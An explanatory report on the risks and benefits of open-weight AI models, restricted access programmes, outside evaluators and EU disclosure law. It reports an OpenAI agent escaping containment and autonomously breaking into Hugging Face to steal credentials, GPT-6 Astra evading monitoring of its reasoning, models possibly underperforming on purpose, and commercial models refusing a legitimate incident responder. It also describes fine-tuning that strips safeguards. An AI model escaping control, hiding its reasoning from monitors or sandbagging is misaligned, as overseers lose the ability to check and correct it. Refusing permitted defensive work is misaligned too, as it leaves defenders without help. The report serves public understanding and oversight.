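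Sharing weights with a limited group can be as irreversible as releasing them publicly. Meta offered the first Llama model to approved researchers on 24 February 2023, and by 3 March the weights had leaked to the public. Meta at first tried to remove the copies.

A developer that is unsure about a model has a reason to wait, since it can publish the weights later but can never withdraw them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call this asymmetry one of the defining features of the problem. Several of them work for Z.ai, which itself publishes the weights of its GLM models. But waiting also has a downside for people who could have used the model in the meantime.

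### Users can remove the safeguards

Developers usually wait until late in training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone with the weights can train it further. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier attempts to make such safeguards resist tampering and concluded that hostile fine-tuning could consistently undo them within a few hundred steps, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. This is probably because late training mostly suppresses a model's knowledge rather than removing it. Separate filters on a model's inputs and outputs are even weaker, because a user who runs the model privately can leave them out.

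According to Casper and colleagues, users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Only one person needs the skill to alter a model, since others can download the altered copy. Safeguards can also weaken by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users damaged them through ordinary fine-tuning, and standard tests often missed the change.

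The largest models are harder to alter because full fine-tuning needs far more memory than most criminals have. For this reason, Tse and colleagues think the danger from frontier open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

### The developer can't see misuse or repair the model

Once a company has published a model's weights, it can no longer watch for suspicious requests or close accounts, and has little besides its licence to prevent misuse. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that people in China used Meta's models for military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited.

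Flaws in an open model are also hard to fix, because the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anybody install it. Every product still using the old version keeps the flaw, and if many products depend on the same model, they may all fail in the same way. Bengio and colleagues add that attackers can study an open model at leisure to find weaknesses that similar closed models share.

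There is much stronger evidence that developers lose control of open-weight models than that catastrophe follows. Özcan and colleagues acknowledged in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of these models, though they warned against treating this as proof of safety. People can also get around the safeguards on closed models with clever prompts. And keeping weights closed only helps if nobody steals them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of theft by December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to keep out the most capable attackers.

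### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If late training only hides knowledge, a developer might do better to keep the model from ever acquiring it. O'Brien and colleagues, most of them from EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained some on all the data and others on a version without text related to biological threats.

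The team filtered the text in two stages. First, software searched every document for terms on a list that another model had compiled from 24,453 scientific papers on sensitive biology. About 91.6% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed. The rest went to a small language model that the team had trained to distinguish sensitive biology from harmless biology, and its classifications determined which documents to keep. Both stages together took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search had flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents, many of them presumably harmless.

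The team measured the result with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, when guessing should score 25%. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder format that doesn't list the choices. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and the team found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

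The filtered models also held up well against attempts to put the knowledge back through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. This was over ten times as much text as the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly weakened those safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

Ten thousand steps took O'Brien and colleagues about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and they accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect the shortage of good material to be a bigger obstacle, because the harmless dataset and questions they used had cost over $200,000 to produce, and a dangerous collection would need rarer expertise.

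Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using a fact that a search tool or the user supplies. A safeguard added after training helped with this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood every attack the team tried. The team also taught a model false biology, which often raised its score on the test. These results come from small question-answering models, none of which was competitive even with other models of its size.

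In their review, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data works best when a developer removes a whole field of science. It works less well on narrow topics and does little against tendencies such as abusive language, which require no specialised knowledge. It may never suit hacking, because defenders need the same knowledge as attackers. Results also depend on how the developer filters. One attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss, which OpenAI examined in its worst-case tests of that model, was ineffective.

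*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) applies data filtering to models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made models of 35 million to 3 billion parameters worse at viral proteins without harming their performance on other proteins, and the effect was greater in larger models. This is encouraging because filtering would be of little use if it stopped working as models grew.

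*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training steps that deliberately worsened the model's predictions of medical text. In a one-billion-parameter model, restoring medical knowledge to the level of an unfiltered model then took an attacker over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. Hospitals would have little use for a model without medical knowledge, so the method still has to work on narrower targets. It also has to work on models hundreds of times larger.

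Several frontier developers have said they filter dangerous material, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Those details would be among the most useful parts of an open-weight model's documentation for outsiders who want to know whether the model is safe to release.

### What people gain from open weights

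Independent researchers can test a closed model's answers, but they need the weights to study how it represents a lie or a dangerous plan internally, or to test how well its safeguards resist tampering by fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with allowing independent safety research on a model near the frontier. In their work on the dangers of open weights, O'Brien and colleagues used Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 to draw up their list of search terms. Because a downloaded copy doesn't change, others can also repeat an experiment on it years later, when a hosted model may no longer exist.

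Outside testing can catch faults that the developer missed or chose not to disclose. With the weights, testers can use the same tools as an attacker and see more realistically what could go wrong. Having more testers also makes it more likely that someone will find a fault, though Bengio and colleagues caution that this isn't guaranteed.

For most users the benefits are more practical. They can keep confidential documents on their own computers and run a model without a reliable internet connection. Open models also cost much less than closed models of similar ability. The Straits Times reported in August 2026 that businesses were becoming wary of rising AI bills. A customer with its own copy doesn't depend on a supplier that may raise its prices, withdraw the model or stop serving the customer's country.

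Access to weights also affects who controls the technology. If a few companies own all the capable models, they decide which languages to support, which subjects to refuse and who can be a customer. With open weights, a university in Nairobi can adapt a model to Swahili without asking permission, and a start-up can compete with the company whose model it uses. People who worry about concentrated power care more about this than about lower prices.

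These benefits are real, but there is little direct evidence of their size. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of open-weight models and had to rely on related figures, such as the nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2024, almost twice as many as a year before. Open weights also spread power less widely than one might expect, because few organisations can afford to run the largest models, and fewer still can train a successor if the developer stops publishing.

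### Hugging Face's defence with a Chinese model

In July 2026, the hosting platform Hugging Face discovered a break-in to its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the entire attack and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The agent turned out to be one of OpenAI's that had escaped containment.

The security team wanted an AI model to help analyse the attacker's commands and malicious code. It first tried leading commercial models, but they refused because their safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", as Hugging Face explained in a passage quoted by Fortune (2026). The team then installed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines and used it to finish the work. Hugging Face advised others to choose a capable model and have it ready on their own infrastructure before an emergency,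 SC Media reported. This avoids refusals and keeps stolen passwords and other evidence on the organisation's own systems.

This is the best practical case for open weights. It also counts against the claim that closed models are the safe ones, since the attacker was using a closed model. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* quotes the security consultant Lukasz Olejnik, who argues that restricting defenders puts them at a disadvantage while attackers can get capable models anyway.

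But the refusals came from rules about who may ask for what, and a developer can change those rules without publishing any weights. OpenAI did so within days by adding Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved organisations fuller access. An analyst quoted by CNA recommended this kind of selective access over removing the safeguards. Arranging it earlier would have prevented the refusals, but the stolen credentials would still have gone to another company's servers, in this case those of OpenAI, whose agent had stolen them.

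Hugging Face also has a business interest in open models, and the incident shows a benefit of open weights but not the risk. Any attacker can install GLM-5.2 as easily as Hugging Face did, and nobody would find out.

### Marginal risk

A fair test of a release should not blame it for things criminals could do already. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open models by marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to that of existing technology. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises their method in six steps, illustrated here with scam emails:

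1. Specify the threat. Criminals might use the model to write emails that trick bank customers.
2. Establish the existing risk. Criminals already send such emails, with or without AI.
3. Examine the existing defences, such as spam filters and the bank's checks on unusual payments.
4. Look for evidence of what the open model adds. It might make the emails cheaper or more convincing than those the criminals can already produce.
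5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainties.

A model may well add little to email scams, because the expensive part of the crime is getting money out of the bank. The fourth step, estimating how much the model adds, is much harder for a biological weapon, since nobody can run the experiment that would settle the question. When Kapoor and colleagues applied their method to existing research on misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, they found too little evidence to say how much open models add. They also found that researchers who seemed to disagree had often examined different steps. Neither side had proved its case by early 2024, and the lack of evidence doesn't mean the added risk is small.

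The result also depends on which model the new release is compared with. An open model that is several months behind the best closed one seems to add nothing if the assessor assumes that criminals can use the closed model freely. But if the closed model's safeguards mostly work, the right comparison is with the best model that criminals can already download, and the new release may add a good deal.

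### How small steps add up

Bengio and colleagues also object that many releases can together add an unacceptable amount of risk even if each adds an acceptable amount. Suppose experts score models on their ability to help with a certain kind of attack. The best open model scores 50, and a model that scored 65 would give serious help to a beginner. Every developer releases a model only if it scores at most three points more than the best open model. After ten releases, each scoring two points more than the last, the best open model scores 70.

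| Release (invented figures) | Score | Added by this release | Added since the start | Allowed by the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 52 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Fourth | 58 | 2 | 8 | Yes |
| Seventh | 64 | 2 | 14 | Yes |
| Eighth | 66 | 2 | 16 | Yes |
| Tenth | 70 | 2 | 20 | Yes |

The eighth release passes the danger level, although it adds no more than the first did. If ten companies made one release each, every company could truthfully claim to have added only two points. A company that stops after the seventh release may achieve little, because a competitor can publish the eighth.

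Developers could instead measure every release from the same starting point. A limit of 15 points above the original 50 would allow the seventh release and stop the eighth. But someone would first have to decide which level is dangerous, and measuring marginal risk appeals to developers partly because it lets them avoid that decision.

Defenders of open release can answer that society's defences also improve. Suppose that better defences raise the danger level by one point with each release. After ten releases, the level is 75 and the best open model scores 70. Open models don't reach the danger level until the fifteenth release, when both are at 80. The objection is therefore weaker the faster defences improve. Software companies can often repair a flaw in days, while a new vaccine takes months at best, which is a reason to be more cautious with biology than with most hacking.

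Marginal risk is still useful for assessing a single release, but it works badly as the only rule for a series of releases, particularly when each developer does its own assessment. In August 2026, the Trump administration told developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, The Straits Times reported.

### The money

A company that sells access to a model has a financial reason to keep the weights closed. It has to recover the cost of training, while anyone who downloads the weights only has to pay for computers to run them.

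Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model cost $500 million to train and that answering requests costs $1 per million tokens. If the developer charges $5, it earns $4 per million and recovers the training cost after 125 trillion tokens. If it then publishes the weights, a hosting company with no training cost to recover could offer the same model for $1.20. Matching that price would leave the developer earning 20 cents per million, so it would need 2,500 trillion tokens, 20 times as many, to recover the training cost. It could still attract customers with better service.

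Customers seem willing to switch between open and closed models. Björkegren cites research on one online marketplace where each type's share rose and fell with its relative price and abilities. A licence can recover some of the income a developer loses by releasing weights, as Meta intends with its terms for Muse Spark Open.

Companies that don't depend on selling access to their models have less reason to keep weights closed. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it loses few sales by giving models away. Doing so may also save it money if outsiders improve the models, and it reduces the risk that a competitor will control technology its products depend on. A cloud company such as Alibaba can give away a model and rent out the computers to run it. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable business to make up for lost sales.

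But this theory explains less than it seems to. Google has an enormous advertising business and a cloud business, yet it keeps Gemini closed. Amazon, the largest cloud company, keeps its Nova Premier model closed. Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026, although advertising was as important to it as ever. A company with other income can afford to publish weights, but it may still prefer to sell access, especially once its model is good enough for people to pay for.

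Old models help separate the commercial motive from the safety motive. A developer concerned only with safety would have little reason to withhold a model that free alternatives have long surpassed, because releasing it would add almost no risk. Yet when OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, it had still not published the weights of GPT-3, which was five years old and far behind the models anyone could download.

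Besides money, developers may keep old weights closed because releasing them might help attackers find weaknesses in newer models from the same company. It might also help authors who want to sue, by making it easier to show which books a model has memorised. Whichever explanation is right, concern about what the public might do with GPT-3 can't be the main reason its weights remain closed.

### What bond markets make of open and closed models

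Investors may also see a difference between open and closed models. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren studied how yields on American government bonds, the annual return buyers can expect, moved around the release of 23 open-weight and 24 closed models between late 2022 and 2025. In theory, long-term yields should rise if investors expect either much faster economic growth, because they then have less need to save, or a catastrophe, because they may not live to use their savings.

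An earlier study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi had found that yields fell around releases, but nearly all of its models were closed. Björkegren added more open ones and followed yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it. Some of these periods overlapped, so he couldn't simply average them. He used a regression that splits each day's change in yield into four parts:

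daily change = general trend + effect of nearby open releases + effect of nearby closed releases + noise

The daily effects add up to a fall in 30-year bond yields of 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around a typical closed release and a rise of 0.11 to 0.15 points around a typical open one. Across all releases combined, the effects roughly cancelled out. The gap between open and closed releases, 0.27 to 0.30 points, would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the method's assumptions hold. The rise around open releases is less certain, and in some checks it couldn't be distinguished from the general trend.

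Other differences between the models don't seem to explain the gap. Björkegren found no similar split between stronger and weaker models, or between Chinese and other open ones. Open models may lead many more firms to borrow and invest in their own AI, which would push interest rates up. Or investors may expect open models to bring faster growth, or greater danger. The bond data can't show which explanation is right, and 47 releases in under three years is a small sample in a period when plenty of other news moved interest rates.

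Share prices would be better evidence on the commercial motive. If investors thought open models took business from closed ones, shares in the big American technology companies should fall when somebody publishes a strong open model. Björkegren found signs of this for 2023 and 2024, but the estimates were too imprecise to rely on. The difference for Google and Amazon turned slightly positive when he included 2025.

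## Can restricted access replace open weights?

A developer can let outsiders use or examine a model without publishing its weights. It can give approved people access to risky functions or let examiners work in its offices, and it can still withdraw the model later. Whether this can replace open weights depends on what the outsider wants. Restricted access doesn't help a hospital that needs its own copy of the model, but a safety researcher may learn more inside the company than from downloaded weights, which usually come without training records.

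### Between public service and download

| Arrangement | Who gets in | What they can see or change | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | Selected customers first, then the paying public | They use the model but can't alter it | The developer, before any stage |
| Vetted access | People and organisations that pass checks | Functions that the public version refuses | The developer, at any time |
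| Researcher programme | Approved academics and non-profits | Cheap or free queries, sometimes fine-tuning | The developer, or the credits run out |
| Embedded evaluation | A few named staff of an outside organisation | Internal models, raw reasoning, some training records | The developer, within the contract, which may have a fixed term |
| Government testing | Public testing institutes | Models before release, sometimes without safeguards | Either side, where the testing is voluntary |

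Özcan and colleagues favour releasing models in tiers, with a developer opening a model further only when it has evidence that doing so is safe. They found no common standard for deciding when it is safe, so each company sets its own.

Access programmes for researchers are modest. OpenAI has offered approved researchers up to $1,000 in API credits, which cover many test questions but don't let researchers examine the model's internals.

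Government testers usually get more access. In August 2024 the American AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI reported in 2025 that the centre had found two flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product that could let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Government testers can also draw on secret knowledge about weapons, which private evaluators usually lack. But under voluntary agreements like these they can only advise, and the company decides whether to release the model.

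### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the first users were organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to get access within days.

According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI restricts Astra's strongest cyber functions because the model was the first to reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety framework. This means it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, after a browser opened a prepared file, Astra broke out of the browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer.

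The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to get around its refusals, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some prompts still got through, OpenAI also runs separate software that looks for misuse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra refuses a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

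Daybreak has two tiers. Individuals can apply for the lower one, Blue, if they are adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check and use a physical security key. Red is for approved businesses, which need it for work such as breaking into their own networks to test them. Members of either tier may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and they can't pass their access on to customers. OpenAI says that buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

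Only Red members get a version of Astra that refuses fewer requests. In September, OpenAI wrote that a small group of testers would get access first and that Blue members would follow. Its later rules, which already cover a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, still give Blue members the standard safeguards on both models. OpenAI says it is working on giving Blue members the version of Astra that refuses less.

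The published results describe Astra's abilities much better than defenders' use of them. TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* quotes OpenAI's figure of 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, but this covers Daybreak as a whole. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities Daybreak access and up to $1 million in credits, and it reports that their teams found and patched weaknesses while the water kept running. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have measured how many attacks the restrictions prevented, which would be hard to do.

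### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic was stricter with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and didn't offer it to ordinary customers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that Anthropic didn't yet have safeguards to block its most dangerous outputs. Nolan (2026) reported that the company was concerned such a model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

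Anthropic chose the members itself. It started with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and added over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Members could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits. Once those ran out, members would pay $25 per million tokens they sent and $125 per million they received.

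Before the launch, the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. The maintainers fixed both. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was inviting about 150 more organisations to join.

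Some observers suspected that Anthropic's warning was marketing. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compared the launch to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019, when OpenAI also publicised the dangers of a model few people could use. The June figure suggests that the warning was more than marketing, although Anthropic reported the count itself, and flaws still need to be fixed after they are found.

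On 6 October Anthropic opened a wider, three-tier programme that security professionals can apply to join. All three tiers give access to Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Mythos 5.1. The original members therefore had about six months' head start, which is close to AISI's and Epoch AI's estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. A much longer restriction might not protect much, because another company could have published an equally capable model by then.

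### What an evaluator can't learn from queries

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, distinguishes three kinds of access. Black-box access lets an auditor send the model questions and read its answers. White-box access also lets the auditor study and alter the model's inner workings. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, code, data and the developer's own test results.

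Internal activations are the intermediate numbers a model calculates while producing an answer. An auditor can record them for statements the model has reason to treat as true or false, and train a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. When the model makes a doubtful claim, the auditor can run the classifier on those activations to see which set they resemble. This method makes mistakes, but it doesn't depend on the model's reports about itself being honest.

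Fine-tuning can also help show whether a model that fails a test lacks the ability, or has it but was trained to refuse or is deliberately underperforming. If a short period of fine-tuning on similar tasks raises the score sharply, the model probably already had the ability.

| Access | What an evaluator can find out | Do open weights provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | How the finished product behaves | Yes |
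| Raw reasoning | Whether the model writes down plans to cheat or deceive | Yes, for models that write it |
| A version without safeguards | What a user could do after defeating them | Users can often make one |
| Internal activations | Signs of knowledge or intentions missing from the answer | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Hidden abilities, and how easily safeguards come off | Yes |
| Training records and earlier versions | Which behaviour the developer rewarded, and when a fault appeared | Usually not |

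Raw reasoning may be getting less useful to auditors. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade monitoring when testers told it to try. The company concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the reasoning, which is a good argument for giving them access to the model's activations.

Some evaluators already get more access than the public. OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, raw reasoning and a version without safeguards for its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR used both through an API, and its list of what OpenAI provided includes neither activations nor fine-tuning. Earlier that year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all let METR test their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

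Even full access to a finished model can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the behaviour behind the break-in at Hugging Face arose long before outsiders normally test a model. Many risks also depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, and querying the model won't reveal those. Apollo tests models for a living, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the Hugging Face case supports it.

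Auditors can get white-box access by working on the developer's computers, under its security rules and a confidentiality agreement, without taking a copy of the weights. Embedded evaluators work roughly this way.

### The September pledges and what followed

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

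Anthropic announced its first such arrangement a month later. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company has begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR will publish its risk assessments. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, but METR may question the redactions in public.

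Anthropic's other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a company risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. This makes Accenture's position more awkward, because a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

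OpenAI signed up four organisations on 16 November. METR will have access to intermediate versions of the model and monitoring records to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire, which specialises in analysing models' internals, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine the controls on them.

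The fourth, the non-profit Transluce, published unusually full terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks, starting in early December, to examine OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on each request for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. It writes that this arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-like access.

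Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's contact for two outside investigations of the Hugging Face attack until the company fired him, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the arrangements and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff.

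Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but judged that the terms fall short of the pledge. That judgement seems right. Anthropic has come much closer to keeping its promise, but only with METR. It is too early to judge the evaluators' findings, since Transluce's six weeks run until about mid-January 2027 and Apollo's four months will take longer.

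### Testers without an invitation

Most outside testers have no agreement with the developer. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues warned that companies' terms of service discourage these testers. A tester who tries to make a model produce something forbidden looks like someone misusing it, and may lose their account or fear a lawsuit. OpenAI, for example, sent warnings to people who probed o1's hidden reasoning.

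Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow the rules for reporting flaws. Companies would also promise not to suspend these people's accounts, and could let an independent body such as a university decide who qualifies. The rules and vetting are meant to stop criminals from posing as researchers. Someone testing a downloaded model has no account to suspend, though the licence still applies.

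### Objections to restricted access

Developers choose their own evaluators, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Companies also choose their financial auditors, but the law sets those auditors' duties and investors can sue them. AI evaluators don't yet have comparable duties or liability. Evaluators that refuse payment, as Transluce does, avoid one source of pressure but still want to keep their access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising evaluations around safety claims that the developer makes and the evaluator tries to confirm or refute. This would at least make it harder to examine only the questions that suit the developer.

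Users can also lose their access. OpenAI apologised to Daybreak Blue users for its own error and told those affected to reapply, without guaranteeing that they would regain access. It will also remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API in February 2027, after which nobody outside the company can repeat an experiment on that model through the API. Developers have a fair reason to restrict access, which is to be able to cut people off, but they need that power only against misuse. A contract could therefore protect well-behaved users with notice periods and a right of appeal.

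Requiring the developer's approval to publish results is a more serious problem because readers can't see what is missing. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the newer pilot, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons but agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. Some confidentiality is reasonable, since a report could give attackers working exploits or competitors a training method. The evaluators have the right to explain how redactions affected their conclusions, which helps readers decide how far to trust those conclusions, but readers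 still can't check some of the evidence.

Small institutions and poorer countries probably lose the most from restricted access. A village clinic is unlikely to qualify for Daybreak Red, and Anthropic's first partners were mostly very large companies. Those left out still benefit when a partner fixes a flaw in Linux or FFmpeg, because everyone who installs the update is safer, but this doesn't help an organisation whose weak point is software written only for itself. OpenAI has announced $1 billion in credits for defenders and intends to extend its support to partner countries. Defenders in other countries will probably continue to depend on open-weight models such as GLM-5.2.

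## What must developers disclose by law?

Until recently, companies decided for themselves what to publish about their models. The European Union's AI Act now requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to disclose certain information, wherever they are based. California has a law on training data, and both California and New York have laws on safety disclosures. None of these laws requires a developer to release weights, data or code, and much of the information developers must disclose goes to regulators or business customers instead of the public.

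### Four duties in the AI Act

Since 2 August 2025, *Article 53* of the EU AI Act has required developers ("providers" in the Act) to keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request. An annex lists what the documentation must contain, including the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training methods, the origin and selection of the data, the computing power and the energy used. OpenAI stopped publishing most of this with GPT-4, so a European regulator can now obtain details about a closed model that outsiders can only estimate. The regulator must keep trade secrets confidential.

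The provider must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. It also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law. A 2019 directive allows anyone to copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not reserved the right, for example through a robots.txt file. The policy must cover how the provider finds and respects such reservations. The provider must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training.

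| Duty | Who gets the information | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Regulators, on request | Exempt | Required |
| Information for companies building on the model | Those companies | Exempt | Required |
| Copyright policy | No duty to publish it | Required | Required |
| Training summary | Everyone | Required | Required |
| Risk assessment, testing, incident reports and security | Mainly the AI Office | Not required | Required |

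### What counts as open source?

The Act exempts open-source models from the first two duties because much of that information comes with the release. The other two still apply because publishing weights reveals little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright.

A model qualifies as open source under the EU AI Act only if its licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and its provider publishes the weights along with information on architecture and use. The provider doesn't have to publish training code or describe the data in the detail that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. "Open source" in the Act therefore means something close to an open-weight model with a permissive licence.

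The Commission is stricter about the licence. Its July 2025 guidelines rule out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, restrict companies above a certain number of users, or require a separate commercial agreement for particular uses. The provider also can't charge for the model. Meta's Muse Glimmer, which has an Apache 2.0 licence, appears to meet these conditions. Muse Spark Open probably doesn't, because larger businesses need a separate agreement before they sell access.

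The EU AI Act's open-source exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", according to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models must also test them for weaknesses, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. Excluding these models from the exemption makes sense because developers can't withdraw open weights after releasing them.

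The threshold is less convincing. Llama 3.1 is well above it, but Epoch AI's estimate puts Kimi K2.5, which performed almost as well as GPT-5, below it. The Commission can designate individual models below the threshold, and it may have to do so often if developers keep making models more capable with the same amount of computation.

### The training-data form, field by field

Providers must write the public summary on the standard form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form covers every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning, and has three parts: general information, data sources and data processing.

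OpenAI and Google have both completed a public summary of training content for recent flagship models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model's release. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro family.

| Field | What the provider must state | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra | Google on Gemini 3 Pro |
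|---|---|---|---|
| General characteristics | Size band and content for each type of data, languages, latest collection date | Top size band for text, images, audio and video; data up to August 2026 | Broad types of content; knowledge cut-off of January 2025 |
| Public datasets | The name of each large dataset, with a link | Common Crawl | No names, only sectors such as education and law |
| Private datasets from third parties | Names if publicly known, otherwise a description | A "diverse set of domains" | Education, scientific reasoning and mathematics |
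| Crawled websites | Crawlers, dates, kinds of site and the main domain names | GPTBot, about March 2013 to May 2026; kinds of site but no domains | A link to its crawlers; kinds of site but no domains |
| User data | Which products it came from | ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs | Google products, including chats with Gemini Apps |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, plus unnamed specialised models | The Gemini 3 family, possibly with internal models |
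| Other data | A description | Work by contractors and experienced professionals | Data from its business operations and workforce |
| Opt-outs | How the provider respects them | Follows robots.txt instructions for GPTBot | Follows robots.txt and a separate control called Google-Extended |
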